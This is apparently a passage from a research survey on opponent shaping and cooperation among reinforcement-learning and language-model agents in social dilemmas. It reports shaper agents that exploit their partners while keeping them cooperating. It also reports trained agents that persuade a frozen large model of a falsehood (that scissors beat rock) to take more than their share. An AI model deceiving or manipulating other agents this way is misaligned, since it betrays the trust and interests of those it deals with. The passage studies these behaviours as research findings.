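In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) have each agent watch its partner's actions and make smaller updates when the partner is unpredictable. They report nearly full cooperation under severe noise in which ordinary learners stopped cooperating. The rule protects existing cooperation but does not steer the partner towards it. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) show that slowing policy updates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can change the basins of attraction without changing the equilibria. Slower updates can favour cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs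 and the discount factor.

### Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues trained several families of open language models with independent policy gradient, each copy maximising its own reward. All of them ended with greedy play in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, although language models learn from human text and often cooperate before any further training.

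In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one as to the other. Each player is privately dealt a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more. The players exchange messages before proposing a split. The best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more. The trained agents reported their hands honestly and then claimed every coin.

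Piche and colleagues' remedy was Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs no second derivatives. It replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)\,A^2_t$$

If agent 1 has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and the update favours actions that also help the partner. If agent 1 has done worse than expected, the update favours actions that hurt the partner. This produces a form of reciprocity similar to tit-for-tat.

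With this term, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. In Trust-and-Split, it scored 41.3 with the term and 29.0 without it. Training is not fully decentralised because each agent needs its partner's advantages, but the trained policy can act without them. Two of eight seeds ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model family diverged under the same settings.

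The method also works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. Agents trained this way reached higher total wealth than PPO agents while spending less on mitigation. The simulation became a social dilemma only after the researchers made mitigation spending 70 times as effective as in the original.

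Models trained without shaping also tend to do poorly in the stag hunt. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on a two-billion-parameter model with independent PPO, and 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. They then replaced one agent with a shaper that updates only after five episodes, while its partner updates after each one. The shaper's return therefore includes the effects of its actions on the partner's learning, and it needs neither the partner's parameters nor its gradients. With one shaper present, both agents learned to hunt stag in every run and earned about 3.96 each per round.

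### Shaping as exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper earned 3.96 per round, while its partner earned 0.10, less than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply and held its cooperation at a level that kept its partner cooperating. Finally, it reduced its cooperation slowly. The shaper also won nearly every round of matching pennies.

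The difference comes from the payoffs. Both hunters prefer Stag–Stag, so a shaper that steers its partner there helps both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best when it defects against a cooperator. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, every run ended in cooperation and the partner earned 2.86. LOLA had a milder effect on an ordinary learner, whose reward rose from −1.99 to −1.54, while LOLA's own reward rose further, to −1.28. Foerster and colleagues expected that someone could find ways to exploit LOLA learners in turn.

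A designer who trains every agent has little reason to worry about exploitation, but can also use simpler methods than shaping, such as shared or randomised rewards. Shaping is most useful to a designer who controls only one agent, but that designer usually cannot see the partner's parameters or rewards, and the partner may be a shaper too.

Reciprocal agents seem to be harder to exploit. Piche and colleagues froze agents trained with Advantage Alignment and trained new agents against them, and the new agents learned to cooperate. Agents trained the same way against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, instead learned to take more than their share, sometimes by persuading it that scissors beat rock.
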